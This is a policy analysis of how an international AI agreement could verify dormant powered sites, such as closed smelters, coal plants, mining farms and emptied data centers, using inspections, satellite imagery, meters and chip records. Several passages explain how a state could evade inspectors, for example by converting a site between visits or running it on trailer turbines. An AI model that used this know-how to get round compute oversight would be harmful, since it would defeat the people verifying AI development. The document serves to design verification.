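The chips would be harder to get than the arithmetic suggests. These 34,000 accelerators are equivalent to about 85,000 H100s, near the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could hide. A much larger idle site would probably stay partly empty for lack of chips.

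### Lead time and the interval between inspections

If converting a dormant powered site takes less time than the gap between inspections, the owner can start after one visit and finish before the next. For example, if inspectors came once a year, as the IAEA typically does at an emptied reactor, and the owner could predict the dates, the owner would have about a year to convert the site between visits.

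At the speed xAI claims for Memphis, the owner could start work the day after a visit, have accelerators running on day 122, and finish a 90-day training run on day 212. That would leave 153 days to remove the chips before the inspectors return. They would find new wiring and cooling equipment, which the owner would have to explain, but the trained model could have been moved anywhere by then.

But yearly visits are enough for conversions as slow as Marble's. There, 626 days passed between the announcement and the report of two finished halls, so at least one yearly visit would have fallen during the work. Inspectors would be unlikely to mistake a data center under construction for an idle mine.

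How often inspectors should visit also depends on what they are trying to prevent. To be sure of seeing a conversion as fast as the one in Memphis before any accelerator runs, they would need to visit at least every 122 days, or three times a year. To be sure of arriving before a 90-day run ends, they would need to visit at least every 212 days, so two evenly spaced visits a year would be enough. The second schedule requires fewer visits, but if the limit were as low as 10^24 operations, a run could breach it before inspectors arrived.

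Surprise visits would help. If visits came at random, the chance of at least one within those 212 days would be about 44% with an average of one visit a year, and 82% with an average of three. These figures assume that the owner gets no useful warning and that inspectors recognise what they see. Even a 44% chance might deter a government that had a lot to lose from being caught.

A careful cheat could shorten the period in which the conversion is visible by designing the halls, buying the transformers and chillers, and assembling sections of the cooling system elsewhere before touching the listed site. The time that matters to inspectors starts at the first visible change, which may come long after the decision to convert. Timelines for the commercial cases mostly start at a contract or the start of construction, and they don't show how short the visible part could become if speed and secrecy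 mattered more than cost. Delivery times for heavy equipment would still limit how soon the whole plan could succeed.

Inspection visits alone work badly for emptied AI data centers. If an owner could refill a hall in four weeks, inspectors would have to come 13 times a year to be sure of catching it. An agreement would need either some kind of continuous monitoring at these sites or a requirement that owners remove enough equipment to make refilling take longer. Inspectors could visit smelters and power plants much less often, because owners have to build new halls there.

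### A fast conversion that a list could miss

The Memphis factory might not have appeared on a list of dormant powered sites, because it reportedly had a grid supply of about 8 MW when xAI arrived, less than the 10 MW reference point used earlier. The local utility increased this to 50 MW in August 2024, only about half of what 100,000 H100s need. A new 150 MW substation came into use in May 2025, long after the cluster had started running. In the meantime, xAI made up the difference with gas turbines brought in on trailers.

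A list based on existing grid connections would have left out the fastest conversion on record. A lower threshold would not solve this, because a company with enough turbines and a gas pipeline can use almost any large building.

An agreement could instead count power from all sources, so that a site would have to be declared once its grid supply and on-site generators together passed the threshold. This would cover a factory like the one in Memphis, but it would be declared only when its conversion was already under way. With a lead time of four months, other states might have only weeks to respond.

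## What would have to be removed before a site leaves the list

The IAEA releases a closed reactor from regular safeguards visits once everything on its essential equipment list has been removed or no longer works. The list covers what a facility needs for its declared operation. For an idle smelter, that operation was making aluminium, so the list would cover the cells that held the molten metal and the rectifiers that turned the grid's alternating current into direct current. But the owner could scrap all of this equipment and the site would be just as useful for AI.

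Inspectors would have to list what the site needs to power and cool AI accelerators, which it has never done. If they treated this as the site's "main process," they could apply the IAEA's six criteria.

### The six criteria applied to a powered site

The transformers, the cooling plant and the switchgear (the breakers and switches that connect circuits and cut them off when something goes wrong) all meet the first criterion, which is whether an item is essential to the main process. The building matters less, since accelerators can run in containers. Fibre matters less still for training, because a state could bring in the data on disks and take the finished model out the same way. On-site generators are essential only where the grid supply is too small. The right to a grid connection is essential only to an owner who obeys the law, since the site can physically draw power without a contract.

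The second criterion is whether the item is easy to buy. Large transformers are not, and switchgear can take most of a year to arrive. Fibre, steel sheds and most cooling parts are easy to buy.

Large transformers also stand out on the next two criteria, because they are hard to reinstall and easy for inspectors to notice. According to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026), they weigh up to 400 tons and are about the size of a two-storey house. An inspector who had photographed the empty foundation could hardly miss a new transformer. Switchgear and fibre are harder to notice, since switchgear is smaller and often indoors and fibre runs underground. Gas turbines on trailers are easy to see but quick to install, as xAI showed at Memphis.

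For AI sites, the closest equivalent to the fifth criterion, significance for safeguards, is how much AI computing an item's removal would prevent. A site can draw no more grid power than its transformers can carry, so removing one lowers that limit, while demolishing a shed has almost no effect.

Almost nothing in an emptied AI data center meets the last criterion, that an item be specially designed for the activity in question. The closest is the pipework that brings coolant directly to the chips, but scientific supercomputers use similar systems.

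| Part of the site | Essential for running accelerators? | Easy to get? | Hard to reinstall? | Would inspectors notice its return? | Effect of removing it | Specially designed for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | Yes, on grid power | No | Yes | Yes | Large | No |
| Switchgear | Yes | Within about a year | Somewhat | Only inside the substation | Moderate | No |
| Grid-connection right | Only for a lawful owner | Depends on the utility | Needs a new application | In the utility's records | Large for a company, small for a government | No |
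| Cooling plant | Yes | Mostly | Somewhat | Usually | Moderate | Only some liquid cooling |
| Building shell | No, containers will do | Yes | No | Yes | Small | No |
| Fibre | Not for training | Yes | No | Rarely | Small | No |
| On-site generators | Only if grid power is short | Varies | Not if on trailers | Yes | Large where the grid supply is weak | No |

These ratings are judgements, and another assessor might rate some items a step higher or lower. Transformers would probably still be the best hardware to remove. Generators should be removed too, because they can replace grid power. North Korea restarted its reactor at Yongbyon without the cooling tower it had blown up, and an owner with enough turbines could similarly run a site without a transformer.

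### How much time the removal would buy

American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, almost two and a half years, for a power transformer in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Making the connection* (2025), a study of the grid equipment market by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The wait was 143 weeks for transformers that raise a power plant's output to grid voltage and 44 weeks for switchgear.

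More recent reports give no sign of a big improvement. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, puts transformer lead times at more than two years, up from about six months four years earlier. Fortune reports that an order can take over three years, and pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits, for high-capacity units, at four years.

An owner converting a site can order equipment on the first day and build the halls while waiting for it. Removing the switchgear would therefore add a few months at most, because the 44-week wait for replacements is about as long as the work at Denton, which took between seven months and a year. Removing the transformers would stretch the same conversion to about two and a half years, adding a year and a half or more.

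That estimate assumes the owner buys a new transformer after giving up the old one. An owner who placed the order two years earlier would lose hardly any time, so an agreement would have to make owners declare equipment on order as well as on site. A used transformer of the right voltage avoids the factory queue, and a government could take one from another substation. Small sites may also have a shorter wait, because a 10 MW site doesn't need a 400-ton transformer and Wood Mackenzie's averages combine all voltages of each type of transformer.

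The delay could also differ between countries. The figures are for the United States, where Wood Mackenzie notes that a 2025 budget law further limits the use of Chinese-built transformers. A site in China would not face this restriction, and the Chinese government could presumably tell a domestic factory whose order to fill first. The same exit condition might delay an American site for years and a Chinese one for months, and American negotiators would quickly point this out.

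### Scarce equipment and specialised equipment

Removing essential equipment works well at a reactor because replacements are hard to make and hard to buy unnoticed. Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the IAEA glossary summarises it, bars countries from supplying a state without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, such as plutonium, unless that material is under safeguards. A state that has scrapped such equipment must either rebuild it or get it from a supplier bound by this rule.

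Utilities, steelworks and solar farms all buy transformers, so an order for one isn't evidence that a site will host AI. The same is true of the rest of a powered site's equipment, and this is the main reason the IAEA's exit condition is hard to copy.

Supporters of full listing could reply that scarcity has some of the same effect as specialised design. If a replacement takes two and a half years to arrive, other states have little reason to care whether the cause is a specialised design or a long queue. Large transformers are also specialised in one sense, since Wood Mackenzie attributes the longest waits partly to the need to design each large unit for its project. Fortune notes that spares aren't kept in warehouses. This reply is convincing in the case of a company that wants to convert a smelter in 2026.

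The argument from scarcity is less convincing for a government or a rich developer, because a transformer shortage mainly delays buyers who can't pay extra. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University led a study of the shortage, published in November 2026. He says in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) that well-funded data-center developers "can pay a premium for speed," and he expects the highest bidders to receive their transformers first.

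They can easily afford it. Wood Mackenzie gives a base price of $1.28 million for an American-made transformer rated at 20 megavolt-amperes, enough for slightly under 20 MW. Six would supply a 100 MW site for about $7.7 million. Building the data center would cost about $1 billion at VanEck's lower rate, so paying three times the normal price for the transformers would add about 1.5% to that cost.

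The shortage may not last, either. Wood Mackenzie expects new factories and weaker demand from renewable energy to shrink the American shortage of power-plant transformers from more than 700 units in 2025 to about 140 in 2030. The Johns Hopkins study forecasts acute shortages by 2030, with almost 15% too few transformers if demand stays high, but Tuddenham reports that supply in the same study would hold up if demand grew modestly. Some brokers quoted in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* say there is no real shortage, only poor purchasing.

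Standard designs would also shorten the wait. The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend them so that one transformer can replace another. The head of Hitachi Energy, a leading manufacturer, says in *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing* (McDonnell, 2026) that technology companies are already becoming willing to accept standardised equipment. Standardisation would be good for the grid, but it would make a removed transformer easier to replace.

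An AI agreement could help end the shortage. According to the Johns Hopkins study, data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortfall in grid equipment. If states agreed to build fewer data centers, the wait for transformers would shorten, and removing a transformer from a dormant site would delay its restart by less.

Negotiators could base the exit on conversion time instead of the removal of a particular machine. A site would leave the list when the agreement's technical body estimated that conversion would take at least, say, 18 months, and the body would repeat the estimate every year. But even if the owner had done everything asked, the site could return to the list because a new transformer factory had shortened the estimate. This could happen within a few years, since Hitachi expects its transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia, to be the largest in the United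 States by 2028.

### The connection as a legal right

The right to use a grid connection can end before or after the hardware is removed. The grid operator PJM (2025) explains that when a power plant closes in its area, the plant's rights to deliver power last for one more year and can pass to a new generator in that time.

In *Proposed Tariff Amendments for Replacement Generation Interconnection Service* (2025), the grid operator PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to approve a separate process for such transfers. The commission accepted the proposal, and the new rules took effect on 30 January 2026, according to the American Public Power Association.

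Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM’s Replacement Generation Interconnection Process* (2026) sets out the conditions. The new generator must connect at the same substation and voltage as the old plant, and it can't exceed that plant's maximum output. The developer must apply within a year of the closure, show control of the site, and generally plan to start operating within three years of the closure or four years of the application, whichever applies. If a plant closed on 30 June 2026, the developer would have to apply by 30 June 2027, and the replacement might not run until the middle of 2029 or later.

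The lapse of a retired power plant's rights to send power to the grid seems a weak reason to take the site off the declared list. The lapse is easy to check because it has a date, but it has little to do with whether the site could host AI, since the rights never allowed the site to draw power. Transferring the rights to a new generator at the site could even make it more suitable for AI, since accelerators could run directly on that generator's output.

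A smelter's right to draw power usually comes from its contract with a utility. TeraWulf could not take over Century's contract at Hawesville, but it signed a new one within seven weeks of the sale, though negotiations had presumably begun earlier. Losing the old contract seems to have delayed the project very little. The project would have faced a much bigger obstacle if another customer had already taken the site's transmission capacity.

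### Three possible exit conditions

An agreement could let an owner take a site off the list by removing the transformers, giving up the connection right, or committing the site to another use that takes up the power.

| Exit condition | What an inspector could check | How it could be reversed | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers removed | Empty foundations, serial numbers and where the units went | New or used transformers, or on-site generators | A wait of two years or more before a large new user could start |
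| Connection right surrendered | The utility's contracts and its plans for the freed capacity | A new application, or a government order | Possibly most of the site's value |
| Power committed to another use | The working business and its meter readings | The business closes or shrinks | Little if there is a buyer, but a site without one stays listed |

Removing the transformers is closest to IAEA practice and the easiest of the three to verify. Inspectors would also need to know where the transformers went, because an owner could bring one back from a nearby yard much faster than a factory could build a replacement. Destroying them would prevent their return but waste scarce equipment. Power Magazine cites an estimate that the US supply of power transformers fell 30% short of demand in 2025. It would be better to sell them to a utility and have inspectors confirm the serial numbers at their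 new location. At some sites, a utility already owns the substation and uses it to serve other customers, so the site's owner couldn't remove anything without the utility's consent.

Surrendering the connection right leaves all the equipment in place, so it works only if people obey the law. A private owner that changed its mind would have to reapply and might wait years. The wait could shorten if US states adopt the Federation of American Scientists' proposal to give data centers temporary grid access while they build their own power supply, which typically takes 18 to 36 months. A government that wanted to cheat could order the utility to reconnect the site. Surrender is therefore useful against companies acting on their own, but it gives other countries little protection against a government that is party to the agreement.

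Removing the grid connection would also be expensive. Judging by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of what delay costs, a developer might pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a 100 MW connection that is ready now. An agreement limiting AI computing would lower that price, but a steelworks or battery factory would want the connection too. Local communities would lose money as well as the owner. The Federation of American Scientists notes that coal taxes once paid for about 24% of the school budget in Boone County, West Virginia, and places like it hope new industry on old sites will replace that money.

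The third condition costs the owner least and leaves the site productive. Inspectors would have to check how much power the new business uses, since a warehouse drawing 5 MW from a 240 MW connection barely reduces the site's latent capacity. One workable rule would require the unused power to fall below the listing threshold. Cryptocurrency mining should not count as another use, because it would leave the site closer to being able to host AI than before.

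This condition is also the easiest to reverse, since nobody has to remove anything. If the new business closes, the full connection is available again. A government could even subsidise a factory until it wanted the power for accelerators. The site would therefore never leave the system completely. Somebody would have to keep reading the meter, and the site would have to return to the list when the power became available.

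The first and third conditions work better together. Suppose a cold-storage company that needs 15 MW buys the imaginary smelter from the graded list, which has a 240 MW connection and three transformers, two of them broken. The company sends all three transformers to a utility or a scrapyard and installs a single 20 MW unit. Inspectors can now see that the site can draw no more than 20 MW from the grid, and the meter shows that it is using 15 MW. The remaining 5 MW is below a 10 MW threshold, so the site comes off the list. If the cold store later closes, 20 MW becomes available and the site goes back on the list. Restoring the other 220 MW would be slow because it would require large transformers.

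For most smelters and power plants, this combination seems the fairest way off the list. The owner can keep whatever connection the next business needs and doesn't have to ruin a site that has no buyer yet. A site without a buyer would stay on the list with its short entry.

An emptied AI data center needs a stricter condition because its owner could refill the halls within weeks. Even after a change of use, the owner would have to remove the cooling and the wiring to the racks, which would make the building more like a mining farm or an old factory. The site could then move from the full declaration to the short entry, and later leave the list on the same terms as a smelter.

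Re-equipping 100 MW of stripped halls would cost around $360 million at the rate Riot expected to pay for fitting out its old mining buildings. An owner who still hoped to rent the building to an AI company would probably rather stay on the list and let the inspectors in than strip it.

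## Whether a revived site would be noticed without a list

A declared list puts duties on owners, and those duties are hard to justify if other states would notice a conversion without the list. A government that suspected a closed smelter was back in use could study satellite images, measure heat, ask for electricity records, trace chips, or hear from somebody who worked there. Most of these methods can show that a site has become active, but it is harder to show that the activity is AI.

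### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, keeps a public database of large AI data centers and measures many of them in satellite images. Its *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

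The cooling equipment is the most informative, because its capacity indicates how much power the computers use. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate each unit's capacity with a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. Analysts counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied in a permit document.

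The model's results were between 77% and 118% of other available figures in the cases where Epoch AI could compare them. Epoch AI had tuned the model on these same cases, so it may do worse on a new site. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 100 MW, the true value is usually between about 70 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Analysts who mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

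Even a rough estimate can contradict an owner's claim about a site. Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data center had reached 1,000 MW, but Epoch AI's researchers estimated from a satellite image that it had only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

All these results come from sites that Epoch AI already knew about. It usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, and only then examines the images. A government hiding a site would try to avoid that publicity.

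On 6 November 2026, the database covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The group concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, so this figure is not a detection rate. Still, a large share of the world's AI computing may be missing from the database even though few owners are hiding anything.

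### Why an idle site is harder to read than an empty field

When a company builds on an empty field, it first clears the land, which is visible even in the free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. New roofs follow within months. At a dormant site, the land is already cleared and the substation and often the buildings are already there, so an analyst has fewer changes to look for.

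The number of visible changes depends on the site. A smelter or power plant needs new halls and cooling, which are visible from above, while a mining farm may only need its fans replaced with other cooling. At an emptied AI data center, all three of Epoch AI's features are in place before the chips return, so the outside of the building may not change at all.

The site's past also provides an innocent explanation for new activity. If trucks and electricians arrive at a smelter that once drew 480 MW, the owner may simply be reopening it. But a dormant site is normally quiet, so the activity stands out more than it would at a working factory, if somebody has earlier images to compare.

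A large AI site might be noticed even without a list because it has to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* identifies cooling as a key reason why outsiders can find large data centers, since huge chillers are hard to hide. Amazon's standard data centers are an exception, because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

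The visible signs fade gradually as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection at 10 MW, whereas Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW. The figures probably differ because 10 MW may be enough for an analyst who is already looking at the right building, but sites below 100 MW attract less news coverage, so the analyst may never think to look at them.

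A revived site of about 10 MW may show few visible signs. Each fan on the Omaha towers provides about 15 MW of cooling, so a 10 MW site with the same equipment would need only one. Other types of cooling would take up more space.

Satellites are of little help in finding smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and conclude that this is probably too little to reveal a secret data center. They also expect that developers will become able to spread one training run over many such clusters. Twenty clusters would have 100,000 H100s and use about 120 MW in total, but no single site would stand out.

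The limit will also shift as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt increases by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that takes 100 MW today would take about 39 MW in two years.

### Heat and electricity records

Thermal cameras measure how warm a roof or a cooling unit is, which helps distinguish a working site from an idle one. This would be most useful at an emptied AI data center, where ordinary images might show no change. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center has started running, but it publishes no error rate for this method. A drone has to fly near the site, so using one in another country normally requires that country's permission.

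Satellites avoid that problem, but they show less detail. Analysts at Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, compared thermal and ordinary satellite images of nuclear sites and found clues they would otherwise have missed. They note that no automatic method can tell whether such a site is actively making weapons. A 100 MW data center should be easier to notice because it gives off nearly 100 MW of heat, but heat alone would not distinguish it from a mining farm of the same size.

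Electricity meters are more precise, because utilities use them to bill customers. A utility would almost certainly notice if a dormant site started drawing 50 MW, but other governments could easily miss it, because the utility that holds the records is under the authority of the government that may be cheating. Published electricity figures often cover whole regions. In a region that uses 10,000 MW, an extra 50 MW raises demand by 0.5%, which is less than a hot day can add.

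Grid meters also miss power that the owner generates. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to start up Colossus 2 in Memphis. Anyone who checked only the local utility's records would have underestimated the site's power. Turbines need permits in the United States, and Epoch AI uses those permits alongside its images, but a government could keep its own permits secret.

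### Chip records

Converting a site also requires AI chips, so other states might notice that chips were missing before they noticed the building. Sales records show who bought the chips, and location records show where they are now. American export controls are a practical test of both kinds of record, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and investigative reporting to estimate how many chips reached China in breach of those controls. It documents nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents missing or diverted by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which includes undetected smuggling, is 660,000, more than twice the documented total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At about 1,000 watts each, 660,000 H100s would need about 660 MW, enough to fill several large dormant sites.

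Other evidence also suggests that paperwork is not enough:

- In a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces, researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for chips under export controls. Where sellers of servers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips.
- American authorities hid location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*.
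- The United States has since allowed some sales of the H200, the H100's successor, under licence. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the licence terms are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

An agreement could improve on this record. China's government has had no duty to help enforce American export controls, but under an agreement it would have to open its own records. However, a government that decided to cheat would have more resources than a smuggler.

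*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, imagines an agreement between the United States and China in 2029. The project estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, and it assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan well. A reader's comment on the follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, quotes the estimate.

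The scenario's promoters use similar figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in giant data centers that are hard to hide and the rest through customer records. According to Hamamoto's summary in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), sales records in the scenario fail to show where about 1% of chips went, and satellite images later help find half of those. This result is an assumption in a story, so it isn't evidence that satellites would succeed.

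Past smuggling is a reason to be cautious about such small percentages. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about 3% of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, which is twice the top of the AI Futures range. This comparison is loose because the two counts may use different units and the Chinese government may know where many of the smuggled chips are. The AI Futures team reports "substantial uncertainty" and says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects.

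The AI Futures range is also about missing chips, not the chance that someone would find the smelter where they were running. Chip records can show that 50,000 accelerators have disappeared, but not where they are.

### Reports from insiders

A conversion needs electricians, pipe fitters and network engineers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six main layers of verification. They consider satellite images and inspections less robust and treat them as supplements.

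This ranking is an informed judgement based on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on measured detection rates. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three human sources are. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught. The main advantage of these sources is that states could start using them soon, without waiting for new technology.

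Insiders also need to recognise a violation. A worker who installs cooling pipes in an old mine will know that a data center is coming, but may not know that the government has hidden it from other states. If the list of declared sites were public, the worker could check whether the mine was on it.

Several weak sources of evidence can be useful together. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post inspired by how banks look for money laundering, suggests combining electricity use, requests for grid connections, building permits, job advertisements and satellite images. MIRI, which published the draft treaty, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that combining methods would make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret.

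Combining sources helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four sources has a 30% chance of exposing a conversion. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But a government might control three of them, such as electricity records, permits and the workforce. If it cut the chance for each of those to 5%, the combined chance would fall to about 40%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why MIRI's conclusion is more convincing for a private company than for a government.

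### Telling a mining farm from an AI cluster

If an idle Bitcoin mining farm starts drawing 50 MW again, its owner may have resumed mining because the price rose, or may have installed AI accelerators. The table compares the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations.

| Evidence | Mining farm | AI cluster | What other states would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 50 MW | 50 MW | Utility records, but these would not help |
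| Changes in power | Mostly steady, with pauses when electricity is expensive | Sharp swings within seconds during training | Detailed meter readings |
| Outdoor cooling | Mostly fans | Often chillers or cooling towers | Satellite images, if the site is large |
| Mining income | Roughly matches the power used | None | The owner's accounts |
| Network inside the hall | Simple | Fast, dense links between servers | A visit |
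| Chips | Machines that only mine | Accelerators | A visit |

Evidence from outside a site can suggest that it is running AI, but it is not conclusive. Some H100s are air-cooled, so the lack of chillers does not rule out AI. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a cluster's work from its power use if a state were trying to deceive inspectors. It might be feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples for comparison. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly concludes that tamper-detecting power meters can confirm how much energy chips use but not what they are computing.

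A site may also run AI alongside other work. AI made up only about 8% of Lake Mariner's capacity in September 2025, so a power reading for the whole site would have revealed very little about the AI.

Other states can often detect a revived mine from outside, but they will usually need access to the site, or the owner's help, to find out what it is doing. A short visit would be enough in most cases, because an inspector can open a few machines and read the model numbers.

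### What a list would add

A list would also give satellite analysts a baseline, because they could order an image of each site when it was declared instead of waiting for a news report. They could then count any chillers added later, which is more reliable than estimating a site's total power from a single image. This would help most between about 10 and 100 MW, where a data center may be recognisable but nobody otherwise has a reason to examine the building.

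A named contact would make false alarms easier to resolve. If analysts watched 1,000 idle sites and wrongly flagged 5% of them each year, they would have to query 50 innocent owners. An owner who had opened a refrigerated warehouse could send photographs and the electricity contract the same day. Without a contact, each query would have to go through diplomats, and analysts would probably start ignoring weaker signals.

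The list could also give inspectors a right to enter the sites on it, which satellites cannot replace. Accelerators at a site declared dormant would be a clear breach even under a chips-only rule, but under that rule inspectors would first need permission to enter.

The information in a declaration may add little for smelters and power plants. These sites are large and well known, and another government could compile its own list from maps, trade directories and old satellite images. Mining farms and emptied AI data centers are harder to identify and change less on the outside, so a declaration would reveal more about them.

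An agreement could also grant access without a list, much as the IAEA's additional protocol lets inspectors request environmental samples from any location. Inspectors would then need some other reason to choose a site, and a refilled data center might show no outward sign of the change.

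## How many sites a list would cover and what it would cost

A list of dormant power plants, mining farms and smelters in the United States would probably have 100 to 300 entries. This estimate is rough because American agencies and laboratories have counted such sites for other purposes, such as finding places for new reactors. It leaves out closed steelworks, paper mills and other idle factories with large electrical connections. Including them could raise the total to a thousand or more.

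### Counting American sites

In 2022, researchers at three US national laboratories looked for coal plants that could be rebuilt as nuclear ones. They identified 157 recently retired sites and 237 operating ones, according to Energy Central's *Could the Nation's Coal Plant Sites Help Drive a Clean Energy Transition?* Deseret News (2025) reports that 24 sites had both retired and operating generators, and excluding these partly active sites from the 157 leaves 133.

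Most of these plants were probably large. Utility Dive reports that the laboratories' further screening left 125 retired sites with room for about 65,000 MW of nuclear capacity. That averages 520 MW per site, though this is the capacity that could be built there, not what the existing lines can carry.

Owners have since demolished some of the plants. Industrial Info, a company that tracks industrial projects, counted 48 projects to dismantle American coal plants, worth $3.29 billion, or about $69 million each. If all 48 were among the 133 sites, 85 would still have their plants. But demolishing a boiler and chimney does not remove the substation, so some cleared sites would also belong on the list.

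A plant's condition can be hard to determine from national data. PNNL's *Using National-Scale Data to Inform Coal Power Plant Redevelopment* (2023) notes that a coal plant may be temporarily offline, mothballed, retired or decommissioned, and that outsiders may need local news to find out which. The condition also changes over the years it takes to decommission, clean up and redevelop a site.

The best count of mining farms is still the one the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) made in early 2024. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (EIA, 2024) explains that the agency found 137 sites through trade publications, company reports, news articles and letters to Congress. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52 of them. CryptoNewz's *EIA Begins Probe on Crypto Mining’s Energy Use Following White House Directive* divides these 52 into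 32 sites of up to 50 MW, nine of 51 to 100 MW, and 11 above 100 MW.

If the other 85 sites have the same mix of sizes, the totals are:

Above 50 MW: 137 × 20/52 ≈ 53 sites

Above 100 MW: 137 × 11/52 ≈ 29 sites

The smallest size band covers mines up to 50 MW, so the number of mines above 10 MW could be anything up to 137. Most of these mines were working when EIA counted them, and no public record shows which have since gone idle. Mining became less profitable in April 2024, when the Bitcoin network halved its reward for each block of transactions, and several owners have converted mines to AI. The lower estimates in the table assume that a quarter of the mines are idle, which is only a guess.

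The US government appears to publish no register of closed aluminium smelters. The country had a little over 20 smelters in 2000 and only a few were still working by the mid-2020s, so 20 is a generous estimate of the number closed. Some of those sites are in use again. EIA found two large cryptocurrency mines at the former smelter in Rockdale, Texas, and TeraWulf has bought the one at Hawesville. The lower estimate assumes that half of the closed smelters have been reused or have lost their electrical equipment.

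| Kind of site | Above 10 MW | Above 50 MW | Above 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired coal plants | 85–133 | 85–133 | 85–133 |
| Idle mining farms | 34–137 | 13–53 | 7–29 |
| Closed smelters | 10–20 | 10–20 | 10–20 |
| Total | 129–290 | 108–206 | 102–182 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 MW shortens this list by only roughly a fifth to a third. All of the reduction comes from mines, because the count of coal plants isn't broken down by size and a smelter normally needs more than 100 MW. The threshold would matter much more for the idle factories that the table omits, since many would fall between 10 and 50 MW. The table also leaves out retired gas, oil and nuclear plants.

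Few AI data centers have been emptied so far, but more could be under an agreement that made countries reduce their AI computing. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to a proposed survey of all American data centers of 1 MW or more.

### China and Kazakhstan

No comparable public count exists for China, and the best evidence concerns Bitcoin. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) cites University of Cambridge estimates that China hosted 21% of Bitcoin mining in December 2021 and Kazakhstan hosted 13%, even though China's government had banned cryptocurrency transactions that year. Cambridge estimated the network's average demand in 2022 at 12,300 MW, so these shares would be roughly 2,600 MW in China and 1,600 MW in Kazakhstan.

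Kazakhstan later restricted mining because of worries about its power supply. In a 2024 survey of miners, the country accounted for only 2.6% of reported power use, which suggests that much of its mining capacity had stopped or moved abroad. Some of the power connections may still be there. But the survey covered less than half of the network and measured something different from the Cambridge estimates, so the difference between them is not a reliable estimate of idle power.

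China was not among the top five countries in that survey, but illegal miners have good reason not to respond. China's idle aluminium smelters may matter more than its mining sites. The country makes over half of the world's aluminium, and each tonne takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a million tonnes of idle annual capacity would represent about 1,600 MW. Other governments could find the larger closed smelters in satellite images, but they would need Chinese grid records to learn which connections still work.

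### A treaty that already lists ordinary industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare thousands of ordinary factories. Its category of "other chemical production facilities" covers plants that make organic chemicals outside the treaty's lists of weapon agents and their ingredients. A state must declare a site that made more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

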